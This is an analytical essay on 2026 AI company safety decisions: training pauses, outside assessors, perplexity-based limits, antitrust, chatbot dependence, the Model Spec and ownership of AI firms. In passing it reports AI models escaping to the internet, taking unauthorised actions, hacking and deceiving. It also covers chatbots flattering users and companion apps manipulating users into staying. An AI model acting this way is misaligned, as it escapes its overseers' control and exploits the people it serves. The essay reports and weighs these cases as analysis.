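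Assessors make the counterfactual test easier to apply. From inside a company, they can find out whether a training run that the chief executive postponed for safety was already delayed by a lack of chips, and whether managers overruled a warning before a launch. Outsiders have so far had to guess at both. Granting access also constrains the companies for longer than a pause does, because access is hard to withdraw without attracting attention. OpenAI's decision is less clearly voluntary than Anthropic's. Anthropic had already set the example, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry.

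METR has already published a report on how far AI has automated research inside Anthropic. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, treats the report as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away. A company trying to calm the public would not have welcomed that reading. But the report appeared on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic listed its shares, and investors may have found the same facts attractive. The arrangement will face a harder test when an assessor finds something that also embarrasses the company in front of its customers and investors.

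### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman published their proposal for limits on superintelligence. Its first principle is that there should be limits on how far AI may exceed people, which can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold. Constantin reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

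OpenAI justifies the first principle by arguing that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This goes further than most safety policies, which allow any level of ability once a developer has shown that the system behaves well. Sparrow raised a similar objection to friendly superintelligence.

Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed people, but they do not explain how it would decide.

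Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian specialist in online learning, concluded in a short commentary that the post was "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He is wrong in principle, because a limit that can be relaxed in response to evidence can still restrain people. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until it has shown that the medicine works, and many medicines never pass. But drug regulators have published rules, their own staff and the power to refuse. Without a first number or an outside judge, an AI company that wanted to pass a threshold could decide for itself that its safeguards were sufficient, so for now Downes's description is close to the practical effect.

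OpenAI's September pause, which stopped its most capable models for 11 days, partly answers Landymore's objection that Altman worries about a pace he could change himself. The proposal adds nothing to that yet, because it does not commit the company to stopping at any particular point.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring a model's capability by its perplexity, which they call OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had proposed perplexity as a shared measure for industry-wide limits, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

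A model that predicts text assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. Suppose it gave the correct words in a three-word text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverses of these probabilities, 2, 4 and 8, which is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

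The measure is useful because researchers can calculate it before the later stages of training begin, and because it usually improves smoothly, which lets a company predict roughly when it will reach a limit. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for doing so "at a real cost to itself", and quotes Pachocki's admission that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Publishing them despite that disadvantage is modest evidence of sincerity, though a company whose scores are improving quickly may also have wanted to show them to investors.

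Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. He argues that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, and that companies could game it easily. He adds that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path".

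His data support the first objection. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had the same loss of about 0.904. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, it is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 2.5 equally likely words. A limit on loss would not have distinguished the two models, although they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability.

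In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, became more capable over time even when their perplexity stayed the same. They improved at about 52% of the pace of the best open models, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75%. If the result carried over to the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a strict limit on perplexity. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies would move money and researchers from pretraining to work the limit didn't restrict.

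A limit based on loss would also be easy to game. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. A company near the limit would want its model to look worse than it is, and could test it on text that is harder to predict. An outside assessor could prevent that by running every company's models on the same secret text. Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning would still apply, so a workable limit would also need a test of the finished model. None of these objections is an argument against having a limit, and Kaplan himself wants shared measures for pacing.

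### Shared rules and antitrust law

When asked why it doesn't just slow down, OpenAI says that cautious labs need shared rules, or less cautious ones will overtake them. Altman and Brockman cite the September pause, which they say came "at a real competitive cost". In July, 1,386 staff of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools for slowing down together.

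This is a good reason to want rules, but it does not explain why OpenAI named no limit of its own. By Kaplan's account, Pachocki had suggested that labs could individually adopt common limits. OpenAI could have published a threshold and promised to respect it as long as named rivals did the same. This promise would not have bound OpenAI if the rivals refused, and it would have given them a definite offer to accept or reject.

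Antitrust law makes agreement among companies harder because it forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, which usually leaves customers paying more for less. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

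*Coordinated Pausing* describes an older scheme in which a developer pauses some of its work if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work too, and all of them resume only when they have met certain safety thresholds. A company that pauses because its own model failed is safe from the charge of collusion, but one that agrees with its competitors to pause when one of their models fails is doing what the subscribers complain of, even if its reasons are good.

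The experts who oppose an exemption have a point, because companies could use safety as an excuse to stop competing. Altman and Brockman themselves write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But under antitrust law, a company can still limit itself, and competitors can generally lobby together for a law that binds them all. Antitrust is therefore a fair explanation for the lack of a private pact, but not for a company's failure to set its own threshold or for its opposition to a safety bill.

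### What the decisions cost

| Decision | What prompted it | What the company gave up | Main risk addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Hugging Face incident; Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks of some reinforcement learning | Loss of control and misuse |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model reached the internet | 11 days of training and testing its best models | Loss of control |
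| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | A release planned for October | Unauthorised actions |
| OpenAI admits assessors | Concern about safety; perhaps outside pressure | Some secrecy | Accidents and loss of control |
| Anthropic's training delay | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks on one model | Theft and misalignment |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Fear of runaway self-improvement | Two weeks' research use of each new frontier model | Loss of control |
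| Anthropic admits METR | Concern about safety | Some secrecy and control over what METR publishes | Accidents and loss of control |

Each of these decisions cost something, at least before counting its benefits. The shelved model and the September pause probably had the highest immediate cost. OpenAI described "a real competitive cost," but neither company has published an estimate of what it lost.

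Anthropic's training delay is perhaps the best evidence that concern changed a decision, because no accident forced it. The rise in the share price weakens this evidence, but Amodei could not have been sure beforehand that the price would rise. The August pause is also fairly good evidence, because it followed a threshold OpenAI had already written down. Together, the delay and the pause make it hard to argue that concern about AI never affects what these companies do. Critics can still argue that the effects are small compared with the dangers the leaders describe, and the estimate of 2 to 3 days supports that.

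### Whether the decisions address dependence

None of the companies gave the risk of people coming to depend on AI as a reason for its decisions. They worried about models escaping, hacking, deceiving or improving themselves without supervision, and about thieves and criminals getting hold of the models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists loss of control, misuse and serious economic disruption as the risks that call for a slower pace. Economic disruption is the closest of these to dependence, but Anthropic cited security and alignment, not jobs, as the reasons for its delay.

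Slower progress could still help indirectly by giving schools, employers and governments time to preserve human skills, but the delays would have to be far longer than those so far. A benefit office that needed several years to train new staff would gain nothing from a delay of three days or even four months.

Safety work may also increase dependence. A hospital will hand few decisions to an agent that ignores its instructions, but may hand over many once developers have made it reliable. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and later released a better-behaved successor, it protected customers from one danger and made it more sensible for them to rely on its products. A company can therefore succeed completely at the kind of safety it pauses for and still leave people more dependent, though this isn't a reason to prefer unsafe AI.

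The proposal of 30 November is the most relevant of these measures because it concerns the gap between AI and people as well as the behaviour of AI. If a limit kept that gap small enough for experts to follow a model's reasoning, a doctor could still reject an AI's diagnosis for good reasons. Perplexity would be a poor guide to the size of the gap, because it measures how well a model predicts text, not whether anyone can understand or replace the model.

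In April Altman wrote that OpenAI would sometimes need to make sure it had solved serious "alignment, safety, or societal problems" before going further. The company has since paused twice over alignment and safety. Widespread dependence on AI would be a societal problem, and OpenAI has not said how much dependence would justify a pause.

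## What AI companies have decided about everyday reliance on chatbots

A pause in training does little for someone who already asks a chatbot every morning what to do. Smaller decisions by the company that makes it may determine whether that person comes to depend on it, such as how readily the chatbot gives an answer and whether it encourages the person to ask a friend. A company can make most of these decisions without an agreement with its rivals, so they are a good test of whether concern about dependence has any effect. They matter only if people do come to depend on chatbots. Researchers have begun to measure whether people depend on them for companionship, decisions and skills, but have hardly begun to measure whether people depend on them for income.

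### Company and loneliness

OpenAI helped run a large experiment on loneliness, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic). Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence, which covers feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being without it.

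By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who used it longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. The link with dependence was the strongest. But the researchers did not control how long people used it, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

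Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, and nobody averaged more than 28. Emotional dependence was low after the first week, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The trial therefore mostly covers light users and provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, adds that the researchers first measured dependence at the end of that week, so any dependence that formed in the first few days would not show up as a change.

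Emotional dependence rose more steeply with daily use among people assigned impersonal topics than among those who could discuss anything. Practical help may therefore create attachment too, and a company that looks for dependence only in intimate conversations could miss it. People who spoke with a chatbot that had a warm, expressive voice were less dependent than people who typed for the same length of time.

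*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial with the comparison group that the larger one lacked. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games, and the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) is less reassuring. It links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. The link is statistical, and could be partly explained by some people already withdrawing from others.

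Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, cite further studies on both sides. In some, chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did, and some users of the companion app Replika said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Others associate AI companionship with more loneliness on average, and find a subgroup whose emotional dependence grows. Most likely, a few minutes a day does most people little good or harm, but a minority become attached, and a company that looked only at its average user would miss them.

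### Decisions that people hand to Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Handing a decision to Claude counted only if values were at stake, so asking it to fix a spreadsheet did not count.

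Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle included a moderate or severe case of any kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, the most common use. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, even the 0.076% that seriously risked distorting someone's view of reality would amount to 76,000 conversations.

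Some users sent messages exactly as Claude had written them and came straight back for the next one. Others asked whether to shower or eat first. Among conversations with moderate or severe signs of dependence, about a quarter involved people who lacked or had rejected other support. In about one conversation in 5,500, users showed signs that they had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message Claude had drafted. The true figure is probably higher, because few people go back to a chatbot to complain about its advice.

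These figures do not show how many people depend on Claude for decisions, because the researchers examined each conversation separately and could not see who came back every day. An AI model rated severity, and its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Among conversations that users had rated, cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a change in Claude, in its users, or only in the kind of user who leaves a rating.

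Perhaps the most important finding for the companies is that, in more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when the conversation had moderate or severe potential to disempower them. They did so less often when they had handed over a judgement or an action and showed signs of regret. A company that trains its chatbot on ratings could therefore reward it for deciding things for people, since users give most ratings before anyone knows how the decision turned out.

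Sharma and colleagues checked whether this happens with a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, such as requests to be told what to do, and had Claude produce up to 32 replies to each. Picking the replies that the preference model scored highest barely changed how common disempowering ones were, so in this test the training signal did little to encourage or discourage them.

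### Skills that fade without practice

Real doctors may lose some of their skill in months, whereas the staff of the imagined benefit office lost theirs over some years. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues that followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. These doctors examine the bowel with a camera, and their work is commonly measured by how often they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The centres had begun using AI in some examinations to point out suspicious growths.

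The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the drop, then in roughly one of every 17 unassisted examinations after its introduction, the doctors missed an adenoma they would have found a few months earlier.

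Nobody randomly assigned the examinations, and the patients may have differed in the later months. The AI in the study was also not a chatbot. The review found no other study with direct evidence that doctors' skills decline after they use AI.

A hospital that uses AI in colonoscopy could weaken its doctors' unassisted skill and get little in return. Randomised trials suggested that doctors find more adenomas with the software on, which might make a loss of skill worth accepting, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that later studies of everyday use have questioned this benefit.

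Evidence about learning is also limited. A Stanford review of AI in education, reported in November 2026, found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Most of this research can't support a company's claim that its chatbot makes students more capable, or a critic's claim that it makes them helpless.

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill does not always mean losing power. Most people today cannot navigate by the stars, but satellite navigation leaves them no worse off. They think the loss matters when people need the skill to see the world accurately, work out what they value or act on those values. Deciding how to treat a friend or whether to leave a job seems to be such a skill, because nobody else can supply the person's own values.

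### What the companies have changed

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, the danger that Sharma and colleagues later described. The withdrawal is weak evidence of concern about dependence, because users were openly mocking the flattery and a company that cared only about its reputation would also have withdrawn the update.

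That October, OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT to discourage emotional reliance that replaces contact with other people, and that it would add tests for such reliance to its routine safety testing of new models. These measures are better evidence of an aim to reduce dependence than any of the pauses in training, because dependence was their stated target.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would have done this anyway. Singh and colleagues cite *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit from the same year over the suicide of a sixteen-year-old who had become isolated and dependent on a chatbot for support. Any company facing such a case has both legal and human reasons to act, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

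Anthropic published the findings of Sharma and colleagues, which include unflattering facts about its own product, and featured them on its website in *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026). A company indifferent to dependence would have had little reason to count the people who can't decide whether to shower. Publication also gave rivals and lawyers something to quote. But it suited Anthropic's reputation as the careful company, so the net harm to the company may have been small.

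In July 2026 Anthropic introduced Reflect, a monthly recap that lets people reflect on how they use Claude. Jalloh (2026), in *Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini All Shipped New Features Nobody Announced*, reports that it became generally available on 24 November, including to people who don't pay. The recap appears only for people who have turned on Claude's memory, and the app did not announce it. A person who relies on Claude for every decision might learn something from seeing a month of requests together, but she would have to find the feature first. Anthropic could test whether the recap helps by showing it to a random half of its heavy users and comparing what the two halves ask for afterwards.

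Some makers of companion apps have done the opposite. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises an audit of how six major apps responded when users said goodbye. Five used emotional manipulation, including appeals to guilt, hints that the user would miss something and descriptions of physically holding the user back. In a test on ordinary adults, these tactics made people stay longer. General assistants such as ChatGPT are a different kind of product, but the audit shows that making a chatbot harder to leave can keep people on it longer, so a company that declines to do this gives up some potential usage.

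OpenAI has also launched a product that could make people rely on it for more. Karo (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Might Be the Biggest Deal for AI Beginners Since ChatGPT*, describes Dots as always-on agents that learn and track a user's goals and can act on the user's behalf. Karo worries that beginners will learn less because Dots hide their reasoning, but also says that a Dot can save people hours. Someone whose illness makes paperwork exhausting could use those hours to do more for herself, so relying on a Dot for forms could make her less dependent on relatives for other things.

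### What the Model Spec means by human agency

OpenAI's most general statement on the subject is its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026 and named human agency as one of five values, alongside faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves".

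Strengthening people's ability to choose is more demanding than leaving them alone. A satnav that always offers a driver a choice of routes respects her choices, but she may never learn the way. To strengthen her ability to choose, the satnav would have to make her better at finding routes. On the plain meaning of OpenAI's words, a chatbot that gave excellent advice for years would fall short if its user became worse at deciding.

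The more detailed guidance is mainly about respecting choices. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a model can go wrong either by following instructions too literally or seeking immediate approval, or by privately deciding what someone "really" wants and acting on that. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant facts or to a chance to think more carefully. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that she may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has made.

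Kant would have approved of the last point, since a chatbot that acted on its own idea of a user's happiness would resemble the paternal ruler he opposed. Tocqueville might have been less satisfied, because he feared a power that people gladly let decide for them, and the guidance gives users considerable freedom to let a chatbot do that. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

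Developers' freedom to change the defaults matters as much as users' freedom to do so. A firm that builds a companion app on OpenAI's model may want its customers to keep talking. If the model's support for users' agency is only a default, the firm can presumably weaken it, and customers would lose that protection without having chosen to. OpenAI could prevent this by letting only the user switch it off.

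Mowshowitz found the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. His assessment makes it harder to argue that naming agency as a value changed what the company does. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so nobody can judge the company's conduct from the document alone.

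### How far anyone tests for it

When it published an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI said it had begun gathering prompts to test how well models follow each principle. Such prompts can show whether a model gives the desired reply to a request, but they can't show whether using the model for a year strengthens a person's agency, making her better at choosing for herself, or weakens it.

CoMPASS, a test by Singh and colleagues, comes closer because it follows a conversation as the user grows more attached. An AI model plays one of four people, such as a recently widowed retiree looking for something to do, and talks to a chatbot for up to 12 turns. Depending on the conversation, the simulated user treats the chatbot as human, becomes affectionate, or hands over decisions and replaces friends with the chatbot. In the most demanding version, it does all three. Two AI models, one of which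 also plays the user, then score how far each reply resists or encourages the behaviour. One of the seven scores covers accepting decisions that the user hands over.

Singh and colleagues ran 800 conversations with eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. According to the main judge, six of the eight models encouraged the behaviour significantly more when the simulated user did all three things at once than in ordinary conversations. Models from the same company behaved much more alike than models from different companies. This suggests that the companies' training choices matter and that a company could reduce the problem.

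The results are less certain for dependence than for the ranking of models. The judges reached opposite conclusions in 10 of the 24 comparisons the researchers had planned. Their agreement on two of the three scores in the dependency measure fell below the minimum the researchers had set before the study. The OpenAI models were also older than the October Spec, so the results can't show whether the Spec changed anything.

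Singh and colleagues have published their code, so running the same conversations on a newer GPT model would take little work. Sharma and colleagues have published the instructions they used to classify conversations, so OpenAI could count how often ChatGPT users hand over personal decisions. Neither test would show whether people's judgement had improved, because that would require following the same people over time and sometimes asking them to decide without help.

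### A user who asks every day

Suppose Leila asks a chatbot every evening to settle something personal, such as whether to accept an invitation or how to answer her sister. She pays for the service and likes it. On the scale that Sharma and colleagues used, repeatedly asking what to do about significant matters counts as moderate, and handing over many decisions in several parts of her life would count as severe.

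The Model Spec is fairly easy to apply on the first evening. GPT should answer her question, mention anything important she has overlooked and leave the choice to her. If she writes "just tell me", following that clear instruction respects her choice.

By the fortieth evening, GPT may have a record of the earlier ones. That record would show that Leila likes having someone else decide, but also that she may be losing the habit of deciding for herself. OpenAI's guidance on context encourages GPT to learn her preferences from past conversations, which favours another quick answer. But according to Mowshowitz's summary of the guidance, GPT should also check when it expects that a person might not endorse their request on reflection. The Spec therefore seems to favour occasionally asking Leila whether she would like to work it out herself first, and accepting her answer.

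| Reply | Fit with the Model Spec | Fit with what Leila asked for | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides at once | Acceptable if she insists | Exact | Good if she keeps coming back |
| Asks which way she is leaning, then gives its view | Probably the best fit by default | Partial, since she has to think first | Depends on whether she finds it helpful or tiresome |
| Refuses to decide | Poor, because it overrides her choice | None | Probably bad |

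The middle reply resembles the benefit software that hides the AI's answer until staff have decided. It takes Leila half a minute and keeps her in practice. She could reasonably object that she is an adult and did not ask for lessons. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't a problem in itself, and a person who is ill or grieving may have good reason to let someone else choose dinner. So it matters that she can turn the question off and that she occasionally has to decide again whether to keep it off.

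The effect on revenue depends on how the company charges. Suppose Leila pays a fixed subscription of $20 a month, each answer costs the company 1 cent, and the middle reply eventually reduces her questions from 30 a month to 15. (These numbers are invented.) The company then earns $19.85 a month from her instead of $19.70, so a subscription seems to remove the conflict between revenue and independence.

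If Leila needs the chatbot less, the company saves 15 cents a month, but she might also cancel. If subscribers like her have a 4% chance of cancelling each month, they stay for 25 months on average, and each is worth about $493. If needing the chatbot less raises that chance to 6%, they stay for under 17 months on average, and each is worth about $331, a third less. Even a rise to 4.04% would wipe out the saving. A company that sells subscriptions therefore has little reason to prolong Leila's conversations, but a strong reason to keep her dependent on the chatbot.

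Advertising gives the company another reason to keep her talking. If it charged her nothing but showed her an advertisement worth 2 cents with each answer, its monthly revenue from her would be 60 cents if she asked 30 questions and 30 cents if she asked 15. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. That gives outsiders a reason to ask for evidence that OpenAI doesn't design answers to increase use, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI does.

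The conflict could also disappear if Leila noticed she was handling her sister better and valued the chatbot for it. Her chance of cancelling might then fall to 3%, and she would be worth about $662. People pay teachers and coaches who try to make themselves less necessary, but they usually know they are paying for that, whereas Leila wanted an answer.

OpenAI or Anthropic could find out which case is more common. The company would ask users like Leila for permission, give a random half of those who agreed the middle reply for three months, then compare how well the two halves handled a few decisions alone and how many in each had cancelled. If the users given the middle reply became more capable and stayed, the company could adopt it and lose nothing. If they became more capable but left, adopting it anyway would cost the company revenue. That would signal concern about dependence more clearly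 than a pause in training, because the company would have measured beforehand what it was giving up.

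## Who would own the systems people depend on

Leila does not own the chatbot she consults every evening. The company that runs it can raise the price, change how it answers or close her account, so she depends on the company's managers as well as on the chatbot. If she could run a copy of the model on her own computer, she might need it just as much, but the company could not take it away.

Ownership matters even more when people depend on AI for income. If AI systems did most of the work, their owners would receive much of the money that employers now pay in wages. Everyone else would live on what the owners chose to give them or what the law made the owners pay. This is probably why the Sri Lanka Guardian put Altman's remark about dependence next to figures on how much AI investment goes to San Francisco. An AI that looked after a reader in Colombo would belong to a foreign company, and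 she would have no vote on the laws that governed it.

### What Altman and OpenAI have promised

Altman warned in August about a few companies or people controlling AI. According to SiliconANGLE, he said "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future" and worried that people frightened of AI would be willing to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE's reporter took this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei, who wants governments to be able to block dangerous systems. Altman's warning was therefore also an argument against a rival's policy, though it may still have been sincere.

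OpenAI had made similar commitments in its April principles. In them, Altman promised to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few" and wrote that AI labs should not make the key decisions about AI alone. He thought governments might need new economic models so that everyone could share in the value AI creates. He also acknowledged that OpenAI might sometimes have to trade some of people's empowerment for more resilience, which is close to the trade he criticised in August.

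In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that a good future could not be one where a few institutions control "most of the capability and most of the upside". Outsiders can partly check this standard, because companies disclose who owns their shares and who appoints their directors. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced alongside the post that it had filed to sell shares to the public, so outsiders could soon check the company more closely.

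### Who owns and controls OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and reorganised in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company after the reorganisation, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

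EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. They are probably worth much more now, since *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives a valuation two and a half times the one at the reorganisation. According to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the foundation has more assets than any other American charity. But OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, and $167 billion divided among 8.3 billion people is about $20 each.

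The foundation has more control than a 26% stake would normally give it. It appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the foundation can veto new model releases. However, almost the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards after the reorganisation, so to restrain the company, the foundation's board would mostly have had to restrain its own members. The main exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee and attends the company's board only as an observer.

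Government pressure helped shape this arrangement. Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, acknowledges in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company made several changes after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Taylor thinks the changes improved the company. The structure is good evidence that public officials can influence who controls an AI company, but weaker evidence that its leaders would have shared control without that pressure.

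The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or roughly 2.5 cents for every $100 it held at the end of the year. That comparison is a little unfair because the foundation received its stake only in October. 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026) reports that the foundation more recently approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. Its first large commitment, of $25 billion, is for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. This could do enormous good, but it would not provide an income to people who lost their jobs to AI.

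### Anthropic's votes, shares and bills

Anthropic's founders have kept control of the company's votes and promised to give away most of their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a single share held by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. That share pays them nothing, and they could keep their say over it after giving away 98% of their other shares. Stock market investors together have at most 49.9% of the vote, so they generally can't outvote the founders if the founders agree with each other.

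A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's board. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, says the trustees are meant to be independent and to have no financial interest in the company. This could protect the public from investors who want Anthropic to take more risks. But Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely.

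Each founder holds about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80% of them, which comes to some 1.3 billion shares in total. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into what it calls its Public Benefit Fund. These large gifts may satisfy someone who worries mainly about poverty, but they don't address worries about domination, because the fund's shares carry no votes and the founders' pledges leave their controlling share untouched.

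Both companies are public benefit corporations, which the law requires to consider people besides their shareholders. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so a customer who had come to depend on Claude could not.

Anthropic's spending plans also limit how generous it can be. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion he says it had on hand. The rest has to come from customers or new investors, which will make it harder for the company to sell a product that customers gradually stop needing. In OpenAI's principles, Altman defends similar purchases by arguing that more data centres will make AI cheaper for everybody. He may well be right, but OpenAI will also need a great many people to keep paying for its products.

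### Money in politics

Whoever owns AI systems can also try to influence the laws that govern them. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were backing Leading the Future, a network of political groups with $100 million to spend. The network includes a super PAC, an American campaign group that may raise unlimited sums if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. It supports politicians friendly to the AI industry and opposes those it thinks are holding the industry back. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, notes that it campaigned successfully against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wanted stricter rules for AI.

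Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that the super PAC had received $75.8 million by the end of June, including $25 million from Brockman and his wife Anna. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz had given $25 million each. On these figures, four people gave nearly all of the money, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise that democratic processes would make the key decisions about AI.

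OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has never given to a super PAC or a candidate, and that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity. Transformer found the separation less clear, reporting that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had advised on setting up the network. The director of an affiliated group also told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money.

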